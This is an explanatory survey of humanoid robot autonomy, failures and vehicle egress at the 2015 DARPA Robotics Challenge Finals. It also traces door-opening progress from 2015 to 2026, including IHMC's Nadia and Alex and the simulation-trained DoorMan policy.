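After the Finals, Atkeson and colleagues, who had competed as WPI-CMU, asked the teams to explain in writing what had gone wrong and how much autonomy they had used. Participation was voluntary, and many teams answered. The researchers combined these answers with their own review of the videos.

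They wanted to settle two disputes. The first was with Tartan Rescue, the other Carnegie Mellon team, whose tracked robot CHIMP had fallen while WPI-CMU's two-legged robot had not. Some people argued that CHIMP would have stayed up if it had moved as slowly as its rival. The second was about the Japanese teams. The Japanese press had blamed their disappointing results on a lack of autonomy.

The teams' approaches to autonomy were surprisingly similar, especially among the leading Atlas teams. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even for a single task. Operators marked targets in images and point clouds. Software kept the robot balanced and planned its walking, which operators could correct. When everything went to plan, the operator typically only had to mark the object.

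In their view, the most autonomy anyone could have expected was a robot that could follow an order such as "Turn valve 204 counterclockwise 360°". It would have needed a map to find the valve, a library of ways to turn different valves, and a method for choosing and adapting the right one. No robot came close. Most teams' libraries held one plan for each task because DARPA had told them so much about the course, though CHIMP's library was much richer.

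Marion and colleagues used the MIT team's records to count the movement plans that came from the automatic sequence and those that an operator built by hand, for example by setting a target for the robot's arm. Operators could still review the automatic plans. The counts leave out driving, which operators controlled directly.

| Task | Day 1: automatic | Day 1: by hand | Day 2: automatic | Day 2: by hand |
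|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Door | 4 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Valve | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Wall | not attempted | not attempted | 19 | 11 |
| Surprise | 4 | 12 | not attempted | not attempted |
| Rubble | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stairs | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In total, 79 of 108 plans (73%) were automatic. The main exception was the surprise task, which teams could not prepare for, where 12 of 16 plans were built by hand. The rubble task looks highly autonomous in the table, but MIT had planned the footsteps before the contest because it knew exactly how the blocks would lie. Its software could plan footsteps over unfamiliar ground, but the team chose not to use that ability.

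Knight (2015) reports in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* that Gill Pratt of DARPA called the robots "mostly just puppets". The description is fair in that the human operators, rather than the robots, understood the task. But it undersells the software, which set the forces under an Atlas's feet 1,000 times a second. No operator could have done that over a slow radio link.

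More autonomy did not reliably bring a better result. According to Knight, NimbRo used nine operators during different tasks, and one of them at times wore a virtual reality headset and moved the robot by gesture. Yet NimbRo matched MIT's score and took 16 minutes less. The robots were too different for a clean comparison, but this result counts against the idea that too little autonomy explains a poor score.

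### Why runs failed

Atkeson and colleagues found no robot that fell because it moved too fast, but haste did affect the operators. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a failed task, a reset or a long delay. The researchers came to see operator errors as the biggest threat to the robots' stability and performance.

Just after IHMC's robot finished its second run, its operators told it to walk in a triumphant circle on top of the stairs, and it lurched to one side and fell. Popular Science reports that the robot's hip was damaged from falls the day before, and that the operators, working out of sight in a garage, could not hear the crowd shouting. They gave an unnecessary command without knowing the robot's condition, an error that a better display might have prevented.

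Despite a great deal of testing and practice runs, IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance. A bug contributed to IHMC's fall on the stairs on the first day. MIT's robot fell on the second day after it dropped the drill, because its next movement turned its pelvis past 180 degrees. The software recorded the new angle as −180, as though the robot had suddenly spun a full turn, and the controller became unstable. Extensive randomised testing had never produced that movement.

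Another MIT bug disrupted several tasks on the first day. The sequence left out a step to switch off the program that used the robot's ankle to control the throttle. This left the ankle in the wrong position when the robot tried to get up, and the robot fell out of the vehicle. MIT had never seen the problem because its laboratory was too small to practise driving and getting out in one go. The fall broke the right wrist and damaged sensors in the arm. The operators had to build six plans by hand at the door, which took almost four minutes longer to open than on the second day, and they skipped the wall because turning on the drill needed both hands. The team fixed the bug before the second run by adding one step.

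Robots also broke down without falling. WPI-CMU's Atlas ran for only hours, or at most days, between failures. If failures happen at random and a robot averages five working hours between them, a one-hour run has an 18% chance of being interrupted. At an average of 24 hours, the chance is still 4%. The forearms were especially unreliable. WPI-CMU replaced the left one on the second morning, and the right one failed as the robot began to cut the wall. This wedged the drill and pushed the robot backwards, but software detected the danger and stopped the movement in time. MIT and WPI-CMU had both chosen methods that needed two hands for the drill, which WPI-CMU later called a huge mistake. IHMC used one hand and cut the wall on both days.

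The forearm motors could also overheat and shut down. During MIT's second run, a sensor showed that the wrist was too hot while the robot was cutting, so the operator had to stop and let it cool. MIT thought the cut had gone wrong for another reason, but the drill switched itself off after five minutes, so the delay left no time for a second attempt. NimbRo's motors overheated too. The two winners, KAIST and Schaft, had both put a lot of work into cooling.

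Some runs also had radio failures that DARPA had not planned. On the second day, WPI-CMU's robot stood in front of the stairs for at least six minutes while the clock kept running, even though that zone should have had full communications. CHIMP apparently lost its link during several tasks that day, including the drive, and crashed the vehicle. Atkeson and colleagues thought the robot could easily have stopped by itself. Programmers had assumed the connection would be as good as the rules said.

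### How far to trust the self-reports

The study is useful because teams could describe errors that no video would show, such as a wrong click in the control room. But teams that report on themselves also decide how to classify their own mistakes. In their paper on WPI-CMU's robot, Atkeson and colleagues wrote that MIT suffered from operator errors on the first day. Marion and colleagues attribute MIT's fall from the vehicle that day to a bug, which the operators noticed but failed to correct in time. If both accounts refer to the same fall, it could count as either an operator error or a bug. Any ranking of causes is therefore rather uncertain.

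The researchers were not neutral either. Their team had deliberately gone slowly to avoid mistakes and finished seventh, just behind the six teams whose operator errors they emphasised. They did not publish a count of failures by cause, so "biggest" is a judgement.

Norton and colleagues provide a partial check because they were outside observers. They sat in the control rooms of the 20 teams that agreed to take part, watched all 23 robots on the course, and recorded attempts, times and critical incidents. They found that the balance between operator and robot mattered, which is consistent with Atkeson and colleagues' emphasis on operators, but the finding is a correlation among 20 very different teams.

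### Better interfaces or better robots

Atkeson and colleagues concluded that work on the human interface was the most cost-effective way to improve robots' performance. Operators made errors under pressure even after months of practice. The researchers wanted interfaces with no typing, few choices and an "undo" function, and suggested that the best one might be a large green button for "go" and a much larger red one for "stop".

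An experiment at MIT supports part of this. One operator had the robot walk to a valve and turn it ten times with each of four versions of the interface:

1. The operator set the walking goal and controlled the arm by hand.
2. The operator placed a model of the valve, and software planned the movements.
3. Software also fitted the model to the valve.
4. Software also ran the steps in order while the operator supervised.

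The added automation saved time, and the times varied most when the operator did everything by hand. Because the second and third versions improved the robot's planning and perception as well as the operator's screen, the experiment is better evidence for sharing work with software than for redesigning the screen.

Dennis Hong, whose team finished 13th, said in Computerworld's *Separating science fact from science fiction in robotics* that the contest had advanced locomotion and humanoid robots, "but not really in autonomy". Robots were still faster with human operators, according to the article. Teams had an hour to score points, so they had good reason to let a person do the difficult seeing and deciding.

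Atkeson and colleagues acknowledged that specialists in hardware and control dominated many teams, which often used standard software libraries for perception and got mediocre results. The teams compensated by "over-relying on the human operator" and on the slow, always-on link. Students with the right skills were going to companies working on self-driving cars.

The advice about interfaces was probably right for a team trying to win in 2015. MIT was able to fix its fatal ankle bug overnight, and in two weeks it halved its time for getting out of the vehicle by refining the sequence of steps. Nobody could have solved robot perception in two weeks. But the researchers never compared how much work different improvements would take, and even with a perfect interface, someone would still have had to find the valve. The operators hid how little the robots could recognise and plan for themselves,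 which the surprise task briefly exposed.

Software has since taken over some of that work. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), an operator types "wheel valve" and the system finds the valve on an industrial panel. In the most automatic mode, the operator raises two fingers and then makes a fist to confirm, and the robot reaches out and grasps the valve by itself. In every mode, a person still guides the quarter turn of the valve.

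## Getting out of the vehicle

Driving earned more points at the Finals than any other task, according to Krotkov and colleagues. Getting out of the vehicle, or egress, was among the four tasks that earned the fewest. Some robots fell or ran out of time before reaching the wall or the stairs, but this explains less of the low score for egress because it came straight after driving.

Schwarz and colleagues used videos to estimate how long the top five teams spent on each task in their better runs:

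| Team | Driving (min:s) | Getting out (min:s) |
|---|---|---|
| KAIST | 0:50 | 4:13 |
| IHMC | 1:30 | 4:53 |
| Tartan Rescue | 1:57 | 13:56 |
| NimbRo Rescue | 2:00 | 3:39 |
| RoboSimian | 4:26 | 8:38 |

All five took longer to get out than to drive, and KAIST took five times as long.

### Why driving was easier

The driving course was a lane about six metres wide, with barriers that forced the vehicle to swerve. The robot only had to press the accelerator and turn the steering wheel. Marion and colleagues report that one MIT operator used a slider to set the angle of the robot's ankle on the pedal, and another used a video-game steering wheel to set the angle of its wrist. The robot stayed seated, so it did not have to balance, and the operators had live video with little delay.

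NimbRo's driver had only a few practice runs before the event, all with the engine off, but completed the course on the rehearsal day and on both days of the Finals.

Getting out of the car involved the robot's whole body. In *Full-body Motion Planning and Control for The Car Egress Task*, Liu, Atkeson and colleagues describe how WPI-CMU got its Atlas out and report that no team had tried this at the Trials. No part of the robot was fixed to the car, so it could lose its balance at any point, and the cabin left little room to move. The robot could measure contact forces only at its hands and feet, so it could not detect a knee or its back pressing against something. Liu and colleagues compare the task to a fat person climbing out of a car in a diving suit and a heavy backpack.

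MIT also started late. Russ Tedrake, a professor on the team, says in a recorded MIT lecture that he had expected DARPA to drop the task, and that the team worked on it seriously only in the final month.

### What teams changed on the vehicle

Before each run, a team had five minutes to modify the vehicle without tools. DARPA also put a platform about 13 centimetres high on the driver's side for robots to step onto.

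An Atlas weighed about 180 kilograms and did not fit behind the steering wheel, so it sat in the passenger seat and reached one foot across to the pedal. It got out on the passenger side, but the platform was on the driver's side. It could not step all the way down to the ground, so MIT, IHMC, TRACLabs and WPI-CMU each added a platform or step. The Trooper team had its Atlas slide out on pivoting metal rails instead.

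Other changes made driving or getting out easier. IHMC built a hydraulic pedal for the passenger side and a sprung handle for the steering wheel. NimbRo fixed two wooden bars to the wheel so its robot could turn it with an open gripper between them, and added a small foothold for getting out. *Strategies for driving and egress for the vehicle of a humanoid robot* (Dong, Ju and colleagues, 2016) describes a plate that helped a DRC-HUBO+ step down safely. According to Popular Science, teams modified all but one of the vehicles.

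WPI-CMU replaced the seat cushion with a jig that held the robot's hips in place and, because the vehicle had no door, mounted a wooden bar on top of the dashboard for the robot to lean on. These changes made the exit more repeatable, but because of them the result is weak evidence of how the robot would have left an ordinary car.

### One exit, step by step

WPI-CMU's robot first let go of the wheel and moved from its driving posture to a fixed starting posture. It replayed stored joint movements without checking its surroundings, which was reliable because the jig always held the hips in the same place. Tedrake says that MIT's robot once got its hand stuck on the steering wheel at this stage.

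The robot then lifted its right foot out of the car and onto the platform, supported by its hips, left foot and both wrists. Without the jig it could easily have slipped and twisted, because its small, rigid pelvis had little grip on the hard seat. The extended accelerator pedal, which the team had added for driving, was now an obstacle that the robot could not see. An operator watched through cameras on the robot's knees and could adjust the foot's path.

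Next the robot stood up inside the car. This took its weight off the seat, so it leaned its chest on the wooden bar and kept both wrists and both feet in contact. The chest had to meet the bar as planned. In the team's last ten tests before the Finals, one attempt failed because the chest plate had bent and another because someone had fitted the bar incorrectly.

Still leaning on its chest and arms, the robot shifted to the right and brought its left foot out. Its left knee and foot hit the car unexpectedly, but the controller handled the contact. Before each foot landed, the software tilted the foot upwards and set the target torque at the ankle to zero, so that the sole could settle flat on the platform without jolting the robot.

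The robot then took its chest off the bar and stood with both feet on the platform. It still had to step down and walk to a marked square two metres wide. Egress counted only when every part of the robot touching the ground was inside the square.

This method worked in a battery test, at the rehearsal and on both days of the Finals. Four successes are too few to establish high reliability, because a robot with the 80% success rate of the last ten tests would succeed four times in a row about 41% of the time.

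### Leaning on the car or balancing on one foot

KAIST, Tartan Rescue, RoboSimian and WPI-CMU used the car for support when getting out. Atkeson and colleagues found that the other Atlas teams tried to touch the car as little as possible and spent a lot of time balancing on one foot. MIT and IHMC had each added a handle for the robot to hold while driving, but neither robot used it to get out.

Leaning on a car is risky for a robot with stiff joints. A motor that holds a joint at a set angle acts like a spring, and the controller's gain determines how stiff the spring is. If a hand has a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre and the car's frame is one centimetre closer than the software calculated, the hand will push on the frame with 200 newtons, perhaps enough to tip the robot. At a tenth of the stiffness, it will push with only 20 newtons. KAIST lowered the gains and also controlled the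 force between the robot and the vehicle, according to *Control strategies for a humanoid robot to drive and then egress* (2015).

Popular Science's *Robots Walking, Robots Toppling, and other Photos from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that RoboSimian got out of the vehicle in both its runs. On the first day, Tartan Rescue's CHIMP caught a limb on the side of the vehicle, and the operators may not have noticed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals CMU CHIMP Gets Up After Fall*. CHIMP kept trying to get out until it toppled back in. It then moved to a clear position and got out.

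Tartan Rescue might have taken second place if its robot, CHIMP, had got out of the vehicle faster. If CHIMP had got out as quickly as IHMC's robot, and nothing else had changed, it would have finished the course in about 46 minutes, four minutes ahead of IHMC.

IHMC's Atlas used stiff position control until it was standing in the car. The team then switched on the robot's usual force-based walking controller, and Atlas walked out. It earned the point on both days.

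NimbRo's four-legged robot had the quickest exit of the top five. The team seated it sideways. It rolled slowly backwards on its wheels out of the passenger side, then stepped down as soon as it could reach the ground. On the second day, an operator triggered the wrong motion, and the team had to abandon the exit and take a reset.

### MIT's fall

In tests, MIT's robot balanced so well in the car that it could stand on one foot while someone jumped on the vehicle. Its fall on the first day of the Finals began because the accelerator program was still moving its ankle. Marion and colleagues call this a bug in the task sequence, but Tedrake says the operators had a checklist of about five items and forgot to switch the program off. Both accounts can be true if the sequence left that step to the operators.

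Tedrake thinks the robot could have balanced even with its ankle moving wrongly, but the ankle moved it just far enough for its tailbone to hit the seat. There was no contact sensor there, so the controller's equations left out the force of the seat pushing on the robot. Then a foot came off the floor. The software that estimated the robot's position relied on the feet staying on the ground, so its estimate became wrong too. The robot shook for several seconds and fell on its face, according to Engadget's *Team MIT's robot lost the DARPA challenge but won over the crowd*.

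Elsewhere on the course, the robot would have tried to take a step to recover or, if that failed, to fall gently. MIT had switched off this behaviour in the car because there was no room for a step. Despite the fall, the team got the point for getting out of the vehicle.

When the robot was sitting and its feet carried less than half its weight, WPI-CMU's software used the pelvis as the fixed point for estimating position. Otherwise, it used the toe carrying more weight. Nobody knows whether this rule would have saved MIT's robot, but it covered a situation that MIT's software did not.

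The results are too few and the robots too different to show which strategy was better. IHMC succeeded twice with little contact, and CHIMP got stuck while using a lot of contact. MIT's fall does show the weakness of planning for as little contact as possible. In a cramped car the robot may touch something anyway, and its controller is then using the wrong equations.

### Why planners avoided contact

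Tedrake says that even if the robot is very close to its planned position, a "change in the contact situation is a big change to the plan". Each part of the body that might touch the car is either touching it or not, so n possible contacts have up to 2^n combinations. The hips, chest, two arms and two feet have up to 64. Each combination has its own equations, because a contact adds an unknown force and a condition that the point of contact must stay still. If each contact can also slide, it has three possible states, and the total rises to as many as 3^6, or 729.

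WPI-CMU's exit had four stages between sitting in the car and standing on the platform. With 64 combinations at each stage, there are almost 17 million possible sequences, not counting the choice of where to place each foot. Most would be useless or impossible, but a planner needs some way to rule them out.

WPI-CMU avoided this search by having people choose which parts of the robot's body should touch the car at each stage. For each of the four stages, software then tried 50 positions for the right toe on the platform and calculated a balanced posture for each position. That still left 50^4, or 6.25 million, possible sequences of postures. Dynamic programming finds the best sequence with about 7,600 comparisons, because it compares postures only between neighbouring stages. The scoring favoured natural postures and small movements, and heavily penalised moving points that were supposed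 to stay in contact.

General-purpose planners were a poor substitute. Many of them generate random postures and keep the ones that are possible. This hardly ever works when the robot must touch a surface, because a randomly placed hand will be above the surface or inside it, with zero chance of lying exactly on it. A planner can get around this by projection, which means adjusting each random posture until it meets the contact conditions.

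Atkeson and colleagues also had a bad experience with TrajOpt, a planner that searches for collision-free paths, especially when getting the robot out of the vehicle. They thought such tools relied too heavily on geometry. A planner can use geometry alone to calculate whether the robot's chest touches a bar, but not whether leaning on the bar will keep the robot upright.

### Smoothing the change of contact

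Even with a good plan, the forces the quadratic program commands can jump when the robot switches from one set of contacts to the next. Suppose a robot weighing 1,800 newtons is standing on its left foot and puts its right foot down. If the controller now divides the weight equally, the force it commands from the left leg falls from 1,800 to 900 newtons in a thousandth of a second.

WPI-CMU faded contacts in and out by putting a heavy penalty on forces at the contacts not in use and changing it gradually. In a simplified version with two feet, the controller chooses the forces λ_L and λ_R that

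minimise λ_L² + wλ_R², where λ_L + λ_R = 1,800

The solution is λ_R = 1,800 / (1 + w). When the penalty w is 1,000, the right foot carries less than two newtons, so it hardly affects the result. As w falls to 9 and then to 1, the load rises smoothly to 180 and then 900 newtons. The real controller also gradually introduced the condition that the foot stay still.

Atkeson and colleagues explain that penalising sudden changes in the commands would not have been enough, because the jumps came from a change in the problem itself. Blending smooths a planned change of contact, but it cannot determine which contacts to use, and it would not have given MIT's controller any information about the seat.

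### The unused handrails

Atkeson and colleagues were surprised that no robot at the Finals held the stair rail, steadied itself against a wall on the rough ground or gripped the door frame. People do these things without thinking, and the researchers point out that even drunk people use nearby supports. Extra contact with the surroundings made such tasks mechanically easier but harder to program.

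The robots' arms were also part of the reason. IHMC decided against the handrail because faulty force sensors in the wrists and friction in the joints made it hard to control how firmly an Atlas pushed or pulled. After an upgrade in March 2015, the arms on MIT's robot could only follow set positions. A robot that holds a rail with a stiff arm may pull itself over if its software has the rail's position even slightly wrong. Ignoring the rail was reasonable with that hardware, but a robot in a damaged building may need every support it can find.

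Atkeson and colleagues thought that robots needed planners that combined geometry with physics, and skin that could sense contact anywhere on the body. They knew of very few planners that could find ways to use new contacts on their own. In an earlier DARPA programme, researchers widely agreed that a dog-like robot could best leave difficult ground by sliding on its belly, but people had to program that movement and add it to the plan by hand.

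### Planning with the whole body in 2026

*Vectorizing Projection in Manifold-Constrained Motion Planning for Real-Time Whole-Body Control* (2026) describes a planner that Digit, a two-legged humanoid, used to move a box between three levels of a shelf. The plan had to keep the robot balanced and satisfy the constraints on its feet and linked joints. In one test, the robot detected an obstacle while moving and planned a new path around it. The software planned these movements itself, but the box's start and end positions were fixed.

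Digit's task only loosely resembles getting out of the car. Digit used both arms and its whole body, but it could support itself on its feet and did not have to lean its chest on the shelf or squeeze through it. An Atlas leaving the car had to shift its weight from the seat to its chest, arms and feet, and then to its feet alone.

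## Opening a door and walking through it, 2015 to 2026

After getting out of the vehicle, a robot at the DARPA Finals had to open a door and go through it. This task is the contest's best measure of progress since 2015, because laboratories have kept timing robots at doors and ordinary doors have hardly changed. Calvert, who develops the software for IHMC's humanoids, made doors his main test. Going through a door is a compact, repeatable task, but the robot has to see, walk, reach, push and keep its balance.

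### From the handle to the other side

The robot first has to find the handle. For *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (2024), Calvert, Penco and colleagues trained an image-recognition network on about 1,000 real and 1,000 computer-generated images of push bars, levers, knobs and pull handles. The network marks the handle in the camera image, and depth measurements give its position. Software then searches nearby for an upright flat surface big enough to be a door and uses that surface to work out which way the handle faces.

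That system could not detect the door frame, so it had to assume the door was closed. Calvert's newer software also works out which side the hinges are on, how far the door is open and whether to push or pull. It tells push from pull by checking for a recess, since a closed door seen from the push side sits slightly back in its frame.

Grasping the handle requires accuracy of a centimetre or two. In an example from his June 2026 dissertation, Calvert has the robot hold its hand three or four centimetres above the lever and then lower it straight down. A hand that comes in from the side can catch on the lever and break a finger.

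Turning the lever and swinging the door are both rotations about a fixed axis. Calvert's software stores each as a "screw primitive", which consists of an axis, an angle θ and a distance d to move along the axis. If the hand starts at p₀, c is a point on the axis and the unit vector a is the axis direction, then after a fraction s of the movement the hand is at

p(s) = c + R(sθ)(p₀ − c) + s·d·a

where R(sθ) is a rotation by the angle sθ about the axis. For a door, d is zero. If the handle is 0.8 metres from the hinge, opening the door by 90 degrees takes the hand along an arc 1.26 metres long. The path starts wherever the hand happens to be, so a slightly different grasp does not require a new plan.

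A spring resists the lever as it turns. Calvert's robots mostly follow positions and do not control force directly, so he sets an angle larger than the lever needs and shifts the axis. The hand then presses on the lever because its target position is beyond the lever. Swinging the door needs less precision, because the hand gives way enough that the axis can be off by a few centimetres or five degrees.

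Once the latch is free, the robot keeps an arm in the way so that the door cannot close, then walks through with an arm or shoulder holding the door back. Humanoids sway as they walk, and the doorway leaves them little room. Nadia, the humanoid that Calvert and colleagues used in 2024, had shoulders 85% as wide as the opening, which would leave less than seven centimetres on each side in a 90-centimetre doorway. With its normal steps, Nadia hit the frame and fell, so the team gave it narrower steps and had its feet straddle the threshold.

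### What a door closer does to balance

Many doors have a spring closer that pushes back as the door opens. If, for example, the closer resists with a torque of 30 newton metres and the handle is 0.8 metres from the hinge, the robot has to pull with 30 / 0.8 = 37.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a four-kilogram bag.

This force is small, but it acts high above the floor. As the robot pulls the handle, the handle also pulls the robot towards the door. To stay upright, the robot has to move the point where the floor supports it towards the door by

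x = F·h / (m·g)

where F is the force, h is the height of the hand, m is the robot's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the hand is one metre above the floor, the shift is about 5 centimetres for an 80-kilogram robot and 11 centimetres for a 35-kilogram one.

The support point cannot move beyond the edge of the feet. If the heavier robot's feet are 26 centimetres long, it has 13 centimetres between the middle of the foot and the toe, which is plenty. If the lighter robot's feet are 20 centimetres long, it has only 10 centimetres, so it would tip forwards if it stood upright with its feet side by side.

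A robot could stand with one foot in front of the other or lean away from the door. But if it leans back, the robot relies on the door to hold it up, so it can fall backwards when its hand slips off the handle.

The robot also has to push harder closer to the hinge. Holding the door back with its shoulder 0.4 metres from the hinge takes 75 newtons, twice as much as at the handle. Some of that force pushes the robot sideways, often while it is standing on one foot. If the foot is 10 centimetres wide, the support point can move only five centimetres to either side of its centre. To balance a sideways push of 37.5 newtons at a height of one metre, the 80-kilogram robot would have to move that point nearly the full five centimetres.

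### Why pull doors are harder

A pull door swings into the space where the robot would naturally stand, so Calvert and colleagues had Nadia stop further back, on the handle side, with its feet staggered. Nadia pulled the door with one hand, blocked it with the other so that it could let go of the handle, and opened it fully before walking forwards. At a push door, the robot can keep walking as the door opens. Nadia got through push doors in under 20 seconds and took about 10 seconds longer for pull doors.

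Calvert timed each phase for Alex, IHMC's newer humanoid, at two doors with lever handles in March 2026:

| Phase | Push door (seconds) | Pull door (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Walk up to the door | 14 | 12 |
| Turn the lever and free the latch | 3 | 4 |
| Open the door far enough | 6 | 15 |
| Walk through | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 31 | 45 |

Operating the lever took about the same time at both doors. Nearly all the extra time at the pull door was spent moving it out of the way and walking around it.

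The robot's body affects how much harder a pull door is than a push door. Calvert cites tests in which ANYmal, a four-legged robot with an arm, used a trained policy and succeeded at 20 of 20 pull doors and 18 of 20 push doors. That difference could easily be chance, but ANYmal's long arm can open a door from a distance and swing it wide in one movement, and its four legs make balance easier.

### Door times in 2015

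Schwarz and colleagues used video to time their robot, Momaro, at the push door in the Finals. It took 2 minutes 25 seconds on the first day and 27 seconds on the second, including travel from the previous task on both days.

On the first day, Momaro came from the vehicle, stopped too far from the door and missed the handle. On the second day, it failed to get out of the vehicle and the reset put it in front of the door, so the 27 seconds are closer to the time it took for the door itself.

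In 2015, Momaro, a robot with four wheeled legs, could already get through a push door in under half a minute with three operators guiding it. One positioned the robot, another moved the arm with a hand-held controller, and a third triggered the finger movement. Momaro folded its delicate fingertips aside, put its hand under the handle and extended its legs, so that its whole body pushed the handle up without grasping it.

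Two-legged robots were much slower. *Human-supervised control of the ATLAS humanoid robot for traversing doors* (Banerjee, Long and colleagues, 2015) describes WPI-CMU's method. According to a thesis from the same project, *Human Supervised Semi-Autonomous Approach for the DARPA Robotics Challenge Door Task* (2015), the operator gave separate commands, and software partly automated recognising the door and moving the robot. Calvert reports that the system took 7 minutes 40 seconds to detect, approach, open and walk through a push door, and 9 minutes 23 seconds for a pull door.

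### Nadia and Alex

IHMC kept its Atlas after the contest. In June 2021, the robot went through a pull door in 106 seconds using a fixed program. It paused for long periods and needed printed markers to locate the door.

Nadia took 27 seconds to get through a pull door in July 2024. Its fastest run took 14 seconds, at a push-bar door in March 2024. In that run, Nadia pushed the bar with its arms while walking continuously.

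Calvert and colleagues credit faster joints, strong arms that cope well with bumps, quicker recognition of the handle and an editor that let them try many strategies. They also let movements overlap. Each action waits only for one specified earlier action to finish, so the robot can raise an arm while it is still walking. They say this overlap removed pauses and doubled the speed.

Alex is fully electric and sees with two colour cameras in its head. It was slower than Nadia partly because its waist turned only 30 degrees each way, half as far as Nadia's, so it could not sweep a pull door open in one movement.

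| Robot | Door | Time (min:s) | What the clock covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momaro, 2015, first run | Push | 2:25 | Travel from the vehicle, opening, going through |
| Momaro, 2015, second run | Push | 0:27 | The same, but from a reset in front of the door |
| WPI-CMU's Atlas, 2015 | Push | 7:40 | Detection, approach, opening, going through |
| WPI-CMU's Atlas, 2015 | Pull | 9:23 | Detection, approach, opening, going through |
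| IHMC's Atlas, 2021 | Pull | 1:46 | Approach, opening, going through |
| Nadia, 2024 | Push bar | 0:14 | Approach, opening, going through |
| Nadia, 2024 | Pull | 0:27 | Approach, opening, going through |
| Alex, 2026 | Push | 0:34 | The same, plus three seconds before the robot moved |
| Alex, 2026 | Pull | 0:45 | Approach, opening, going through |

The time two-legged robots took to open a pull door and walk through it fell from over nine minutes to less than one. This is a large improvement, even though the robots, doors and starting distances differed. The robots also no longer needed an operator for each stage. However, Alex was no faster than Momaro in its better run.

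The recent times also come from single successful runs, and a robot on a longer job can be much slower. On 19 July 2024, the day of its 27-second run, Nadia searched a mock building and went through doorways five times in a demonstration lasting 7 minutes 45 seconds. It took two minutes to walk up to one pull door and get through it, and most of that time passed before it began to pull.

### Reliable opening, unreliable walking

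Earlier that month, Nadia tried to go through three doors in a row by itself. It passed the first two, opened the third and fell while walking through.

Nadia was attached to a hydraulic pump and could not fall safely, so the frames of its practice doors had no top. The doors had real handles and hinges, but only some of the experiments used spring closers.

In April 2026, Calvert ran repeated trials in which the robot Alex approached and opened a push door in all 11 attempts and a pull door in all 12. In January, a Unitree H1-2, a commercial humanoid, had opened a pull door 32 times in a row from a standing start, in about five minutes.

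None of these trials included walking through the doorway. Calvert left that out because Alex's walking controller was not working well enough and a fall could have wrecked the robot. Each robot used the same laboratory door in all its trials, with an operator present. A robot that fails one time in ten would still succeed 11 times in a row about 31% of the time, so the Alex results do not establish very high reliability even for opening the door.

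The robot, Alex, can recover from some failures. In March 2026, a person on the other side of the door repeatedly pulled it shut or held it closed, and Alex's hand slipped off the handle four times. After each of Alex's pulls, its software counted the depth measurements where the open door should have been. If there were too few, Alex went back and tried again. It opened the door on the fifth attempt, waited for someone to move out of the doorway and walked through. The whole run took 65 seconds.

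Wheeled robots have longer track records with doors. Calvert cites a wheeled robot with an arm, which succeeded in 109 of 115 trials in one series and 37 of 42 in another. Such robots do not have to balance on two feet while a door pushes against them.

### How long a new door takes

Calvert calls building a behaviour "authoring". An expert watches the robot, adds and adjusts movements in an editor, and tests them immediately. The expert defines the movements relative to the door, as in the affordance templates of the DARPA contest.

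Programming the robot Alex to go through its first pull door took 11 hours and 10 minutes of active work over five days. After 33 minutes, the robot could free the latch and open the door while standing squarely in front of it. The other ten and a half hours went into getting the robot through. Calvert had to find a stance that kept its knees clear of the door, make it open the door far enough and hold it there, and plan its footsteps. A month later, programming a push door behavior from scratch took just under two hours.

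In March 2026, Calvert adapted the laboratory behaviour to a pull door in IHMC's break room. This door opened on the other side, and his software could mirror the whole behaviour automatically. But its lever had a stronger spring, so the robot had to press harder, and the latch sometimes caught again before the door moved. Calvert added a twist of the waist after the lever turned.

The robot then kept falling as it walked through. The door had no closer, so Calvert could replace the difficult sideways steps that the laboratory door required with easier ones. Alex got through on its own after 1 hour and 54 minutes of work, which is fast for robotics but a long time for an ordinary door in the robot's own building.

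### DoorMan

*Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) describes DoorMan, a door-opening policy trained entirely in simulation and then run on a real Unitree G1, a small humanoid. The policy uses colour images and measurements from the robot's own joints and motion sensors. Nobody scripts the movements for each door. A separate, previously trained controller handles walking.

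The training used reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries many actions and receives a reward for good results. It had three stages:

1. **Teacher:** a policy learned to open simulated doors with information that a real robot does not have, such as the exact position of the door and the forces on each part of the hands.
2. **Student:** a second policy, which saw only camera images and its own body's measurements, learned to imitate the teacher. The student controlled the robot while the teacher supplied the right action for each situation, including those the student got into by mistake.
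3. **Practice:** the student practised by itself and improved mainly from a signal of whether it had succeeded.

The first stage was difficult because early attempts to grasp the handle usually went badly, and the policy was penalised for hitting things or straining the robot's motors. It learned to avoid the handle altogether. The researchers therefore saved snapshots of the simulation whenever a robot reached a new stage, and started some later attempts from them. If only one attempt in 100 reaches the handle and one in 100 of those turns it, a policy that always starts from the beginning will practise opening the door once in 10,000 attempts. With 100 recent snapshots per stage, the teacher reached every stage after about 1,700 rounds of training, while without snapshots it never learned to grasp the handle.

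The third stage dealt with the student's limited view. The teacher always had the handle's position, so it had no reason to keep the handle in sight. In the practice stage, the student made groups of attempts, and the training method scored each attempt against the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and std(R) is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If six of ten attempts succeed and each success earns a reward of 1, every success scores about +0.8 and every failure about −1.2. Training then makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. The student learned to keep the handle in view, and its success rate in simulation rose from 50–70% to 81–86%.

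### Doors that vary in force and appearance

DoorMan's simulated doors were of three broad types: push doors with levers, pull doors with levers, and push doors with bars. The researchers varied the doors' size, handle position, hinge damping and handle resistance. They also simulated the latch, because its release suddenly changes the forces on the robot.

They varied the surfaces and used 5,233 different lighting backgrounds, without copying any of the real places in which they later tested the robot. To measure the effect, they trained policies with different amounts of visual variety and gave each one 120 trials on unfamiliar simulated doors:

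| Visual variety in training | Push lever | Pull lever | Push bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Plain colours and varied lighting | 67.5% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| All textures, fixed lighting | 73.3% | 55.8% | 76.7% |
| All textures and varied lighting | 85.8% | 80.8% | 85.0% |

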